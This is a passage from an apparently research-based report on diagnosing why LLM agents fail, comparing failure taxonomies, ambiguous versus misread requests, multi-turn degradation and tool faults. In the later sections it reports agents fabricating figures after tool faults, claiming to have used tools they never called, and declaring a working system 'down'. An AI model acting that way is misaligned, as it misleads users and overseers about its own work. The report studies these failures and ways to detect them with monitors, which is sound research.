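| Instruction or plan adherence failure: skips or adds steps | 20.5% | 18.2% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Invention of new information | 2.6% | 9.1% | 9.5% | 17.8% |
| Invalid invocation: malformed tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | 20.5% | 34.1% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Intent–plan misalignment | 15.4% | 9.1% | 0% | 6.7% |
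| Under-specified user intent | 33.3% | 0% | 19.0% | 0% |
| Intent not supported: no tool can do it | 5.1% | 6.8% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Guardrails triggered | 0% | 20.5% | 0% | 2.2% |
| System failure: for example, an unreachable endpoint | 2.6% | 2.3% | 14.3% | 0% |

The first four categories are execution errors, and together they make up the largest group in every set, from 44% of the retail runs to 87% of the mixed ones.

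These sets are small. The 33.3% for under-specified intent in retail is 13 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 49%, and the 2.6% for system failure is one run. Still, the gap between 13 of 39 retail runs and none of 44 Magentic-One runs is too large to be explained by chance. GPT-4o produced the retail runs, and 35 of the mixed runs come from MAST, which used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models of that period or earlier. Agents in late 2026 are far more capable, so the table doesn't show how often they fail in each way.

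The checklist uses the label "under-specified user intent" when the agent went ahead without a necessary detail or didn't ask for it, although the name suggests the user made the mistake. In τ-bench, the simulated shopper could often have supplied the detail, which probably explains why Yao and colleagues traced so few failures to the shopper's instructions.

Barke and colleagues define intent–plan misalignment inconsistently. In their list of categories and their checklist, it means that the agent misunderstood the user's goal or constraints. In their guidance on telling similar categories apart, it means that the agent "forms the wrong plan from the correct intent", which is an execution error. They mix the two meanings in one annotated run, where they labelled a coordinating agent's repeated attempts to get information by email as misalignment. They commented that the agent hadn't interpreted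 the user's intent properly and that email was not a good strategy, but a poor strategy doesn't show that the agent misread the request. The 15.4% in retail is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the share of runs that the annotators attributed to misread intent.

*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), a later study that reuses the categories, defines this category as a misunderstanding. The equivalent category in *FAMA* is closer to misread intent as defined here, because it requires that the agent could have inferred the right intent from context or domain knowledge.

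"Guardrails triggered" includes policy refusals and safety filters, but also CAPTCHAs, login pages, paywalls and websites that deny access. The 20.5% in the Magentic-One set therefore doesn't measure how often a safety rule stopped the agent.

### Debates and behavioural abstractions

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies debates in which three to seven models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own, usually for up to five rounds. The researchers collected 3,211 debates among open-weight models, all of which went beyond the first round and ended with a wrong answer. A language model did most of the labelling, using six broad groups the researchers had chosen in advance and narrower labels it helped develop from the traces. For a sample of 200 debates, people described the errors in their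 own words, and 93.4% of those errors fitted one of the narrower labels.

In 94.9% of the failed debates, the group missed a chance to correct an error, and in 83.4% it reached agreement in a flawed way, for example by following the majority without checking. The percentages overlap because a debate could have several labels. The label closest to misread intent, question misinterpretation, applied to 351 debates (10.9%).

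To find out which errors set failed debates apart, Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 debates that ended with the right answer, and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors, which include misread questions, appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates. But in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones, the agents kept a wrong interpretation after someone had offered a correction or an alternative. The labelling procedure differed somewhat between the two sets, so only large gaps like this one are informative. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) reports that agents lacked a way to recover from a tool error in 61% of failed runs, but also in 30% of successful ones.

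Pitre and colleagues also compared debates on the same questions with and without access to supporting documents. On two datasets that require combining several facts, access cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Most failed debates were labeled as showing poor correction or poor agreement, yet supplying the missing evidence prevented about half of the failures on these questions.

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) define failures more formally in *Diagnosing with Insights*. They convert a trace into a graph of steps and record each step's purpose, reasoning, action and result in separate fields. They call this a behavioural abstraction. Each of their ten failure modes is a condition on the graph. For instance, "action mismatch" means that a tool call or output doesn't fit the purpose stated in the reasoning step before it. A language model judges whether the condition holds.

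This makes the definitions precise, but Bi and colleagues' dataset can't show how common the modes are. They created its 303 failed runs by inserting failures into successful ones, roughly evenly across the ten modes.

### How the labels correspond

The table below matches the labels to this report's causes based on their definitions. Many matches are partial, and some labels appear twice because they cover more than one cause.

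| Cause | MAST (Cemri and colleagues) | AgentRx (Barke and colleagues) | Debates (Pitre and colleagues) | Abstractions (Bi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread intent | No separate label; may appear as disobeying the task specification or task derailment | Intent–plan misalignment, under one of its two descriptions | Question misinterpretation | No separate label; may appear as instruction unfollowing or context miss |
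| Ambiguous request | Failure to ask for clarification | Under-specified user intent | None | Insufficient context; wrong context, if the agent should have asked |
| Tool or pipeline fault | None for tools; loss of conversation history or conversation reset, if the software dropped messages | System failure | None | Execution failure |
| Policy refusal | None | Guardrails triggered, which also covers CAPTCHAs, logins and paywalls | None | No separate label; denied permission counts as execution failure |
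| Execution error | Disobeying task or role specification, task derailment, step repetition, missed or premature termination, reasoning–action mismatch, missing or incorrect verification | Adherence failure, invention of information, invalid invocation, misinterpretation of tool output | Other reasoning errors; misuse of tools or evidence | Instruction unfollowing, context miss, missed or premature termination, step loop, action mismatch, invocation issue |
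| No counterpart here | Withholding information from another agent, ignoring its input | Intent not supported | Failures of correction, consensus, coordination and communication | None |

According to Barke and colleagues, four AgentRx labels don't appear in MAST: invalid invocation, intent not supported, guardrails triggered and system failure. Their automatic diagnosis gave 7.6% of 1,022 MAST traces a label with no MAST counterpart. A developer who used only MAST would have to put the shop's lost database update under another heading, such as missing verification, and might then try to fix the agent instead of the tool.

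Bi and colleagues' label for tool errors combines timeouts with denied permissions and invalid input. Their "insufficient context" label applies only when the agent says that information is missing. If the agent in the shop picks the backpack without comment, the run would count as "wrong context", which also includes invented facts.

### Why the shares differ so much

Some of the variation comes from the tasks. A retail shopper reveals details during the conversation, so an agent can fail by not asking. Magentic-One usually starts from a self-contained question and searches the open web, where websites can block it. The cloud agents query live infrastructure, which can be unreachable, whereas the tools in τ-bench work on a small simulated database. The retail set also leaves out correct refusals, because τ-bench counts them as successes.

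The design of the system also affects how often each cause occurs, even when the tasks stay the same. On one set of programming problems, MetaGPT, another simulated software company, had 60–68% fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev but 1.56 times as many verification failures.

The measured frequency of each cause can depend on how failures are counted. Barke and colleagues marked 295 separate failures in the 44 Magentic-One runs and 52 in the 39 retail runs. One Magentic-One run had 22, many of them repeats of the same unsuccessful search. Counting every failure would give that run 22 times the weight of a run with one failure, while AgentRx counts each run once.

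The frequencies also depend on which error researchers count in each run. For one Magentic-One run, the annotators of an earlier dataset chose an incomplete search result, while Bi and colleagues consider a later loop of clicks on the same page more decisive. A content filter ended the run, so a count of final errors would record a policy block.

A cause's share of failures also depends on how often the other causes occur. If a better model had avoided all 17 execution errors in the retail set and changed nothing else, 22 failed runs would remain. The share with under-specified intent would rise from 33% to 59%, although the number of such runs would still be 13.

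## Was the request ambiguous, or did the model misread it?

When an agent picks the wrong item, it misread the request if the information needed to choose the right reading was available to it at the step where it chose. If that information wasn't available, the request was ambiguous at that step, and the agent should have asked. Barke and colleagues also judge under-specified intent by what was known at that point in the run.

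### The test of available information

In the version of the blue bottle story with one order, the agent could see that only a swap would work, so cancelling was a misreading. When both a bottle and a backpack were on order, the agent could see nothing that favoured either item, so reading the message more closely would not have helped.

In a harder case, the shopper has the same two orders, but thirty messages before the request they wrote, "My brother has the same black bottle and we keep mixing them up." That remark explains why the shopper would want the bottle in another colour, so an agent that changes the backpack has misread the request, even if the remark was easy to miss. If the shopper had made the remark only after the change, the request would have been ambiguous when the agent acted.

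People may disagree about weaker clues, such as an earlier question about the bottle's lid. A developer could show several people the trace up to that step and see whether they interpret the request the same way. The developer could also rerun the agent with the clue repeated next to the request. If the agent now reliably chooses the bottle, the original trace probably contained enough information, and the agent failed to use it.

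Available information includes what the agent could have looked up. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark that removes details from long tasks, runs each task repeatedly to see what agents do without them. It counts the ambiguity as benign if agents can infer the missing detail, for example by listing the contents of a folder. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar standard to programming, where it defines a request as underspecified if it lacks information an expert would need to solve the task. It distinguishes this from ambiguous wording, but the remedy in both cases is to ask.

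### Splitting the uncertainty

The test also has a mathematical version. Let *x* be the request, *C* its reading and *Y* the agent's answer or action. If the agent handles the same request many times, the entropy H(*Y* | *x*) measures how much its answers vary. Entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the possible answers with their probabilities *p*. It is zero if the agent always gives the same answer, and one bit if it gives two answers equally often. This total splits into two parts:

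H(*Y* | *x*) = I(*Y*; *C* | *x*) + Σ P(*c* | *x*) × H(*Y* | *x*, *c*)

The first part, called mutual information, is the uncertainty that disappears once someone specifies the reading, so it comes from the request. The second part is the average uncertainty that remains, and it comes from the model.

Suppose the shopper has two orders and is equally likely to mean the bottle or the backpack. The agent changes each of them in half of its runs, so the total uncertainty is one bit. Once the shopper names the item, the agent always changes the right one. No uncertainty remains, so the whole bit comes from the ambiguity of the request.

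Now suppose the shopper has only the bottle on order. The request has one reasonable reading, but the agent makes the swap in half its runs and cancels the order in the other half. The total uncertainty is again one bit. Specifying the reading removes none of it, because there was only one, so the whole bit comes from the model.

However, the model's part can include execution errors as well as misreadings. An agent that always plans the swap but enters the green bottle's number half the time would also have one bit there.

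Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, estimate how much of a model's uncertainty comes from the request and how much from the model, without access to the model's internals. A language model writes several clarified versions of a question, and the model under test answers each version repeatedly. For "Who is the president of this country?", the clarifications name different countries. Uncertainty is attributed to the request when answers differ between clarifications, and to the model when they vary under a single clarification.

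Hou and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that labels questions as ambiguous or clear. The method's estimate of how much uncertainty came from the question's ambiguity ranked a random ambiguous question above a random clear one 71.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 54.9% for a measure of total uncertainty. The figure rose to 89.8% when they replaced the generated clarifications with the dataset's own, so much of the difficulty lies in thinking of the possible readings. Many of the ambiguities in AmbigQA become apparent only after someone consults Wikipedia. On a second dataset, which they built with more obvious ambiguities, the method reached 81.3%.

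The estimate fails when a model is confident in one wrong reading. Suppose the agent cancels the shopper's only order in every run, and the model that writes the clarifications also takes "cancel" literally. All the answers agree, so both parts are zero even though every run fails. The estimate can also wrongly attribute the agent's misreading to ambiguity in the request, because the clarifying model might offer "cancel" and "swap" as two readings when the order details rule one out. Hou and colleagues warn that their method relies on well-calibrated models, whose confidence matches how often they are right.

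### Removing information from tasks

Experimenters can be surer of what a request is missing if they start with a complete one and remove information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues took 500 real software issues that human reviewers had judged sufficiently specified and used GPT-4o to write a vaguer version of each. Agents worked from the full issue, the vague version alone, or the vague version with a simulated user who knew the full issue and could answer questions.

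All six models solved more of the vague issues when their instructions required them to ask questions than when they didn't ask, with gains of up to 74%. By asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance on the full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

The models almost never asked questions without explicit prompting. In another experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave agents either the full or the vague version of each issue and told them they could ask questions, with three levels of encouragement. An ideal agent would ask about every vague issue and no full ones. The last two columns show the errors under strong encouragement.

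| Model | Accuracy, neutral prompt | Moderate encouragement | Strong encouragement | Asked about a full issue | Did not ask about a vague issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% | 6% | 66% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 57% | 51% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% | 93% | 6% |
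| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Llama and Qwen scored roughly 50%, the same as an agent that always asks or one that never asks. Qwen 3 Coder performs about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 on the original issues, so skill at a task doesn't guarantee that a model will notice when information is missing.

The models also asked different kinds of questions. When they had to ask, the Sonnet models explored the code first and asked about what they couldn't find there. Qwen asked immediately, and it asked 6.0 questions per issue, compared with 4.0 for Sonnet 4. Some of Qwen's questions were about details it could have found in the code, which count as available information under the test.

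Sonnet 4 made up for some of the missing detail in the vague issues by exploring the code more extensively, so a failure on a vague issue doesn't always mean that the agent lacked necessary information. The vague versions also contain fewer code snippets and error messages than the vague issues people really write, which further complicates the results.

Later benchmarks vary what information is missing and when the agent can ask for it. *AM-Bench* (2026) gives each of 48 tasks six incomplete versions, in which the goal, the context or a constraint is ambiguous or absent, and finds that these gaps harm performance in different ways. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes LHAW's 285 incomplete tasks, on which models differed widely in how they sought clarification. It also criticises existing methods of deciding whether to ask, because they assume that an answer is equally useful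 at any point in a run. In the shop, the agent can modify an order only once, so it needs to ask "The bottle or the backpack?" before making the swap.

More recent models still rarely ask questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unstated, mostly in tasks that involve finding information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%.

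The models asked 609 questions in total, of which 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out and 53% concerned one the user had already stated. Some of the second group may have been sensible confirmations, since agents often asked for approval when users had requested a chance to review first. On information tasks, agents eventually met the missing requirement in only 10 of the 33 cases (30%) where they had asked about it, compared with 61% for the same requirements when they worked from the original request. The simulated users probably contributed to the lower rate, because 9% of their answers contradicted the task.

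### Requests that arrive in pieces

People often supply missing information later in a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi et al., 2025) studied this by splitting complete requests into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The answer is five hours, because he gains only 12 an hour. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. If the model answers before the user mentions the melting, it might give three hours and then have to revise.

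Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task in more than 200,000 conversations. The models performed 39% worse on average when the request arrived in pieces. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so neither the rewording nor a loss of information explains most of the drop.

The models mainly became less consistent. Laban and colleagues had each model attempt each request ten times. Scores at the 90th percentile, near the model's best, fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles grew by 112%. Models tended to propose complete answers too early, assume the missing details, and then rely on those answers even after the user had supplied the facts.

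By the last turn, the user has supplied all the information the task needs, so a wrong final answer is the model's error even though the first message was ambiguous. Most of these errors resemble misreadings more than execution errors, because the models could do the same tasks when they got the information all at once. Repeating all the pieces in an extra final message raised GPT-4o's score on four kinds of task from 59.1% to 76.6%, compared with 93.0% when it got the whole request at once.

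An agent with tools may act before it has a chance to revise its interpretation. If the shopper writes "cancel my order" and adds "and get me the blue one" a minute later, an agent that cancels the order in between has not misread the message it had, but it can no longer swap the bottle.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the explanation that models are unreliable over several turns. They divide a model's performance into carrying out a task and inferring what the user wants:

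P(*R* | context) = Σ P(*R* | *i*) × P(*i* | context)

where *R* is the response and *i* runs over the user's possible intentions. In their view, models remain able to carry out the task, but infer the wrong intention because people speak in fragments and the model assumes what an average user would mean. They argue that when users omit constraints, the missing information is "simply absent" from the conversation, so larger models and better training cannot solve the problem alone.

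The models succeed when they receive everything in one message, which fits the claim about carrying out the task. But the claim about absent information doesn't fit the experiment, because the simulated user reveals every piece unless the model answers correctly before the end. Liu and colleagues themselves observe that the model usually has the facts but doesn't know how the user wants to apply them.

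The remedy Liu and colleagues propose is further evidence that the conversation contained the necessary information. They add a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The mediator follows general rules that another model derived from five past examples of each kind of task, such as collecting the facts the user gave and ignoring the assistant's replies. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking scored 94.7% when it received complete requests, 60.8% when requests came in pieces, and 81.9% when the mediator combined the pieces. The rules contain no facts about the new tasks, so the mediator must have found those in the conversation. However, the rules may include information about how this simulated user talks, such as that silence about a proposed solution doesn't mean approval. To that extent, Liu and colleagues are right that knowing a user's habits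 helps.

Their argument that scale cannot help is weaker. They cite a loss of about 60% across models of all sizes, but in Laban and colleagues' results, models kept about 60% of their performance. A similar loss in every model could also come from a shared weakness in how developers train them. The two groups partly disagree about what counts as a capability. If following a conversation counts, then the models do lack a capability to some degree.

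Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, found that the loss ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B on a scale from 0 to 1. To test whether a model's own earlier replies mislead it, they also took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced each earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but it also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The user's messages had not changed, so missing information can't explain the failures that became successes. Some of those successes may be due to chance, though. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their most influential edits to single replies, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

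Across all tasks and models, dividing the request lowered the average score by about 0.19, and removing the model's earlier replies raised it by only 0.027. Those replies therefore can't account for most of the loss, at least when the edit removes helpful and harmful ones alike. Removing them raised the score for function calls by 0.223 but lowered it for code by 0.133, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program are useful.

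Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in real chats in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*. In one example, a user asks the model to replace one data-analysis method, UMAP, with another, t-SNE, in their code. The model switches methods but keeps a setting meant for UMAP, which causes a bug. A judge model flagged 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 responses as carrying over something harmful from an earlier reply. In 39 of these, the largest group, the model continued with its earlier approach despite the user's latest instruction. These 39 are misreadings, since the model had that instruction.

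When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the problem disappeared from every flagged response they retested. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can't carry over a reply that has been removed.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that in systems that search documents before answering, dividing a question changes what the search returns, even when the pieces have the same meaning as the original. Part of the drop in performance can therefore begin in the search, before the model has read anything. But the models also did worse with divided questions when there was no search.

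### Changing the user's manner

The way a user talks can also cause failures, even when the task stays the same. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* presents TIPER, a method that searches for ways of talking that make a particular agent fail. It starts with a cooperative simulated user. A language model reads that user's conversations with the agent, then rewrites the user's persona to expose a weakness, for example by having the user give little information or make one request at a time. Automatic checks reject personas that too often cause failures by changing the user's goal or the facts of the task. The final tests use tasks left out of the search.

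GPT-5.4 did worse with the new personas in all 12 settings, by 5.8 to 33.7 percentage points. Its average score fell from 78.4% to 71.6% in retail tasks from a successor to τ-bench, and from 89.9% to 56.2% on the divided maths problems from Laban and colleagues' benchmark. Scores also fell in all 28 combinations of seven agents and four domains, with a median drop of 22.9 points.

The checks matter because a simulated user can make a task impossible by mistake. An audit of 872 conversations from τ-Trait, another benchmark that varies users' behaviour, found that the simulated user made an error serious enough to affect the task in 28.0% of them. People reviewed 150 TIPER failures that had passed the automatic checks. They judged the task valid in 148 and found a specific agent error in 143.

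The size of the effect depends on which model plays the user. In the telecom setting, GPT-5.4's score fell by 25.3 points when GPT-5.4 also played the user, but by less than 5 points when either of two other models played the same persona. The search favours personas that cause failures, so the drops don't measure how agents perform with typical users.

The TIPER study separates agent failures from impossible tasks, but a solvable task can still begin with an ambiguous request, because the user may reveal a necessary detail only when the agent asks. Someone therefore still has to check, for each failure, whether the necessary information was available to the agent. When users added requests gradually, agents often failed to list all the options. An agent that overlooks a requirement from an earlier turn has misread the request. When users gave little information, agents often trusted a user's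 report without verifying it. If a tool could have checked the report, the information was available even though no message contained it.

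## How can a tool or pipeline fault be told from the model's own error?

If a tool returns false data, or the software drops a message before the model reads it, the agent can act sensibly on the information it has and still fail. To the user, this may look exactly like a misread request.

A tool call can go wrong in four main ways. In the shop, where the agent is trying to swap the black bottle for the blue one, they look like this:

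| What happened | In the shop | What the trace contains | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call was malformed | The agent leaves out the item number | A call that breaks the tool's rules, then an error | Execution error |
| The tool was down | The order database doesn't answer | A valid call, then a timeout | Tool fault |
| The tool returned a wrong result without an error | The tool reports success but doesn't save the swap | A valid call and a normal-looking result | Tool fault |
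| The model misread a correct result | The tool lists the blue bottle as in stock, and the agent says it has sold out | A correct result and a reply that contradicts it | Execution error |

Malformed calls and unavailable tools usually produce an explicit error. When there is no error, someone has to compare the tool's result with the database to see whether the tool returned wrong data, and with the agent's reply to see whether the agent misread it.

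### Error codes and schema checks

An explicit error code is the most reliable sign that a call failed. A timeout or an HTTP 503 error (service unavailable) points to a fault outside the model. Other codes are ambiguous. A 404 error (page not found), for example, could mean the site removed the page or the model made up the address.

To find out whether the call itself was at fault, a developer can check it against the tool's schema, a machine-readable description of the arguments the tool accepts. A program can do this without a judge model and gives the same answer every time. The check rejects a call with no item number but accepts one with the green bottle's number, because the schema describes only the form of the arguments.

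The check should use the schema that the model received. If the store renames an argument but the harness still shows the model the old name, the tool will reject a call that was correct under the old schema. The call will look malformed in the trace, but the fault is in the pipeline.

### Two kinds of error in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for software to list tools, call them and return results. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the current specification that covers tool calls, defines two kinds of error:

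- A protocol error replaces the result and carries a numeric code. It covers unknown tool names, malformed requests and server errors.
- A tool execution error arrives as a result with a flag, `isError: true`. It covers failures of an outside service, invalid arguments and broken business rules.

The distinction depends on who can act on the error, not on who caused it. Software that connects a model to tools should show the model tool execution errors so that the model can correct itself, but may withhold protocol errors. The Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for developers who build tools, recommends the `isError` flag for a missing record, a bad argument or a temporary fault in another service. The official software kit also sets this flag for almost any crash inside a tool.

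In the shop, a database crash (a tool fault), a non-existent item number (an execution error) and a rule against changing processed orders (a policy block) would therefore all return `isError: true`. Protocol errors also have mixed causes, because the model may have invented an unknown tool name, whereas a server error comes from the software. The flag or code shows that something failed, but only the message can show what, and tools vary in how much they explain.

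It also matters whether the model saw the error message. The specification used to be unclear about how to report invalid arguments, and some tools reported them as protocol errors. In *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors*, the developer fredericbarthelet (2025) proposed the current rule and gave the example of a flight-booking tool that rejects past dates. When users named only a day and month, the coding tool Cursor typically sent a date in 2024 and repeated the same call three times, because it never received the reason for the rejection. The wrong year was the model's error, but the software caused the repetition by withholding that reason. Someone reading the trace might wrongly conclude that the model couldn't learn from its mistake.

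MCP also lets a tool declare a schema for its results. Servers must return results that match the schema, and the software receiving them should check that they do. This check catches a missing field or a word where a number belongs, but it would miss the false success message about the blue bottle.

### Truncated output and Aegis

A truncated result is accurate but incomplete. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, found that truncation was a common cause of failure in a set of medical tasks. The tool for reading patient records returned only part of a record by default, and the agents often didn't realise this and made decisions from an incomplete history.

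Song and colleagues examined 142 failed runs, totalling 3,656 turns, from airline, retail, file-system, customer-records and medical tasks. They divided each task into subtasks and labelled the first one that failed, ignoring errors the agent had corrected. They also split some tool calls into two subtasks, such as judging whether a reservation change is allowed and making the change, because an agent can get either one wrong.

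GPT-4.1 failed 53 of the 150 tasks used to develop the taxonomy. The numbers below come from Song and colleagues' table of counts, which doesn't always match the percentages in their text. The last column gives the failures after they changed the tools but not the model.

| First failure | Original tools | Improved tools |
|---|---|---|
| Mishandled information from a tool | 14 | 6 |
| Didn't find all the information needed | 13 | 2 |
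| Ran out of turns or tokens | 12 | 8 |
| Didn't follow the user's instructions | 7 | 11 |
| Broke a rule, or wrongly thought an action was forbidden | 4 | 4 |
| Lost track of its place, such as the current folder | 3 | 1 |

The improved tool for medical records showed how many entries existed and how many the agent had already retrieved. All ten failures to find information in those tasks disappeared, although four runs then ran out of room because the agent had more to read. Failures to follow instructions rose from 7 to 11 overall, probably because earlier failures had been hiding them.

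Across three models, the new tools raised success rates by an average of 11.8% in the tasks that Song and colleagues had analysed and 7.0% in new tasks. But a failure that a better tool prevents isn't necessarily a tool fault. Some of the new tools did sums or sorted products by price for the agent, even though the original tools had returned correct data.

The truncated records are less clear-cut, because either the tool could have reported that entries were missing or the agent could have asked for the rest. The previous section's test of available information helps here too. If the tool's description or result indicated that there was more to read, the agent overlooked it. If neither did, it is better to fix the tool.

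### Do agents notice when a tool fails?

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) inserted one fault per run into simulated services for tasks such as booking travel and trading shares. The tool timed out, disappeared, rejected an argument as if someone had renamed it, or returned a wrong value of the right type. A judge model that didn't know whether there had been a fault then read the agent's next message and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

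The agents reacted to 91.3% of the explicit errors but only 58.8% of the wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free runs where the call had succeeded, so 58.8% probably overstates how often they spotted the actual error. Some of the wrong values were obviously impossible, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold. A false message that the blue bottle is on its way has no such clue, and an agent would presumably miss it more often. The agent could look up the order again after the swap, which would show that the bottle was still black.

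Many of these errors also did not show in the final state of the system. Runs with a wrong value ended in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, almost as often as two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task matched each other (63.3%). An agent that reads a false price and repeats it to the user, for example, has given a wrong answer without changing the database.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), the tools ran on real files, databases and a local web server, and each task had a known answer. Four agents completed 2,100 runs with a planned fault. A judge model compared each final answer with the correct one and classed it as correct, fabricated (wrong or unsupported values stated as fact), or an honest failure (the agent gave no result or reported that it couldn't get the data).

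| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result, with no error | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Corrupted output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Between 5.5% and 25.9% of runs ended in fabrication, depending on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% versus 67.6%), but it fabricated more than three times as often. A model's success rate therefore doesn't reliably predict what it does when it fails.

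To check that the content of the tool's result affected how often agents fabricated answers, Kaynar and colleagues inserted faults at the same point in the same tasks and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after an empty one and 16.0% after an explicit denial.

"Fabricated" covers two different behaviours. In one run, the tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up correctly and reported revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750. The agent invented nothing, so the tool was at fault, although a more careful agent might have noticed the missing rows. The other behaviour is stating a figure that appears in no tool result, which is the agent's own error even if a tool fault came first.

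The two studies' results differ on whether reasoning helps. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. Kraishan found that reasoning models reported a problem less often than ordinary models from the same families, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points, and recovered about equally often. Both results can be true, because removing reasoning from one model is a different experiment from comparing models with different training. Kraishan also counted only problems that an agent mentioned, so a model that silently noticed a problem and changed its plan would count as having missed it.

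Telling agents to be careful did little about silent faults. When Kraishan instructed two Claude models to check every tool result, they detected wrong values no more often than before. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to state a value they hadn't obtained from a tool. This reduced fabrication after explicit errors but not after partial results, since agents that haven't detected missing data have no reason to withhold an answer.

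### Comparing the answer with the tool's result

If the agent's answer contradicts a correct tool result, the agent misread the result. If the answer matches a false result, the tool is at fault. If the answer doesn't come from any tool result, the agent made it up.

Kaynar and colleagues automated part of this comparison with a monitor. Before an agent submits its answer, a program extracts the main values and looks for them in the tool results. If the answer is a sum, average or count, the program recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved. A language model checks only whether the answer addresses the right question. In an earlier version, a language model judged whether answers were fabricated. Its 118 rejections included 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

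The monitor raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Part of this gain may come from the advice it also gave agents after errors earlier in the run, because the monitoring model was stronger than the agents. After partial results, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The false revenue figure would pass the program's checks because it is the correct sum of the rows the agent received.

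The easiest contradiction to check is an agent's claim that it used a tool it never called. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) measures these claims and checks them against the trace. If the log is complete, a developer only needs to search the trace for the call.

Song and colleagues tested a suspected misreading by giving the model only the information it had mishandled, such as a list of times to average, without the rest of the conversation. The model then consistently got the operation right. The data was therefore usable and the model could do the calculation, but it failed when the conversation also included instructions and earlier results. If the model also fails in isolation, it may lack the ability, or the tool's output may be hard to interpret.

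### Rules first, then a judge

In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) combined these kinds of check to diagnose errors in agents that search the web. They divided the errors into two levels. System-level errors occur when an agent calls a tool, runs a search or fetches a page. Task-level errors occur when the tools work but the agent searches badly, stops too early or ignores evidence.

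A rule-based program first extracts each tool call and the reasoning behind it, and looks for signs of a blocked page, such as error 403 or a CAPTCHA. GPT-5 then judges whether each call matched what the agent was trying to do. For task-level errors, GPT-5 checks the run against definitions the researchers developed from a sample of traces. Identifying the system-level errors first should stop GPT-5 from mistaking a blocked page for bad reasoning.

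However, the model can be at fault in a "system-level" error, and in the runs of one model, MiroThinker-30B, it usually was. In 4,627 (64%) of the 7,242 steps with a system-level error, the model had chosen an unsuitable tool, for example by putting a web address into a search engine. Malformed calls accounted for only 120. Another 1,256 (17%) involved blocked pages, missing pages or content that the tool couldn't read, and the model may have invented the addresses of some of the missing pages.

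The number of errors is also a poor guide to why a run failed. On GAIA, a set of research questions, 72% of MiroThinker's steps contained a system-level error, yet it answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, which requires long web searches, 25% of its steps contained such an error, and it answered 17% of the questions correctly. Agents often recovered from failed calls, so diagnosing a failure still requires finding the critical step.

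### Giving up on a working tool

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a working tool is unavailable, as some did in the persona study. The reply "our order system is down" is evidence of an outage only if the trace contains a failed call.

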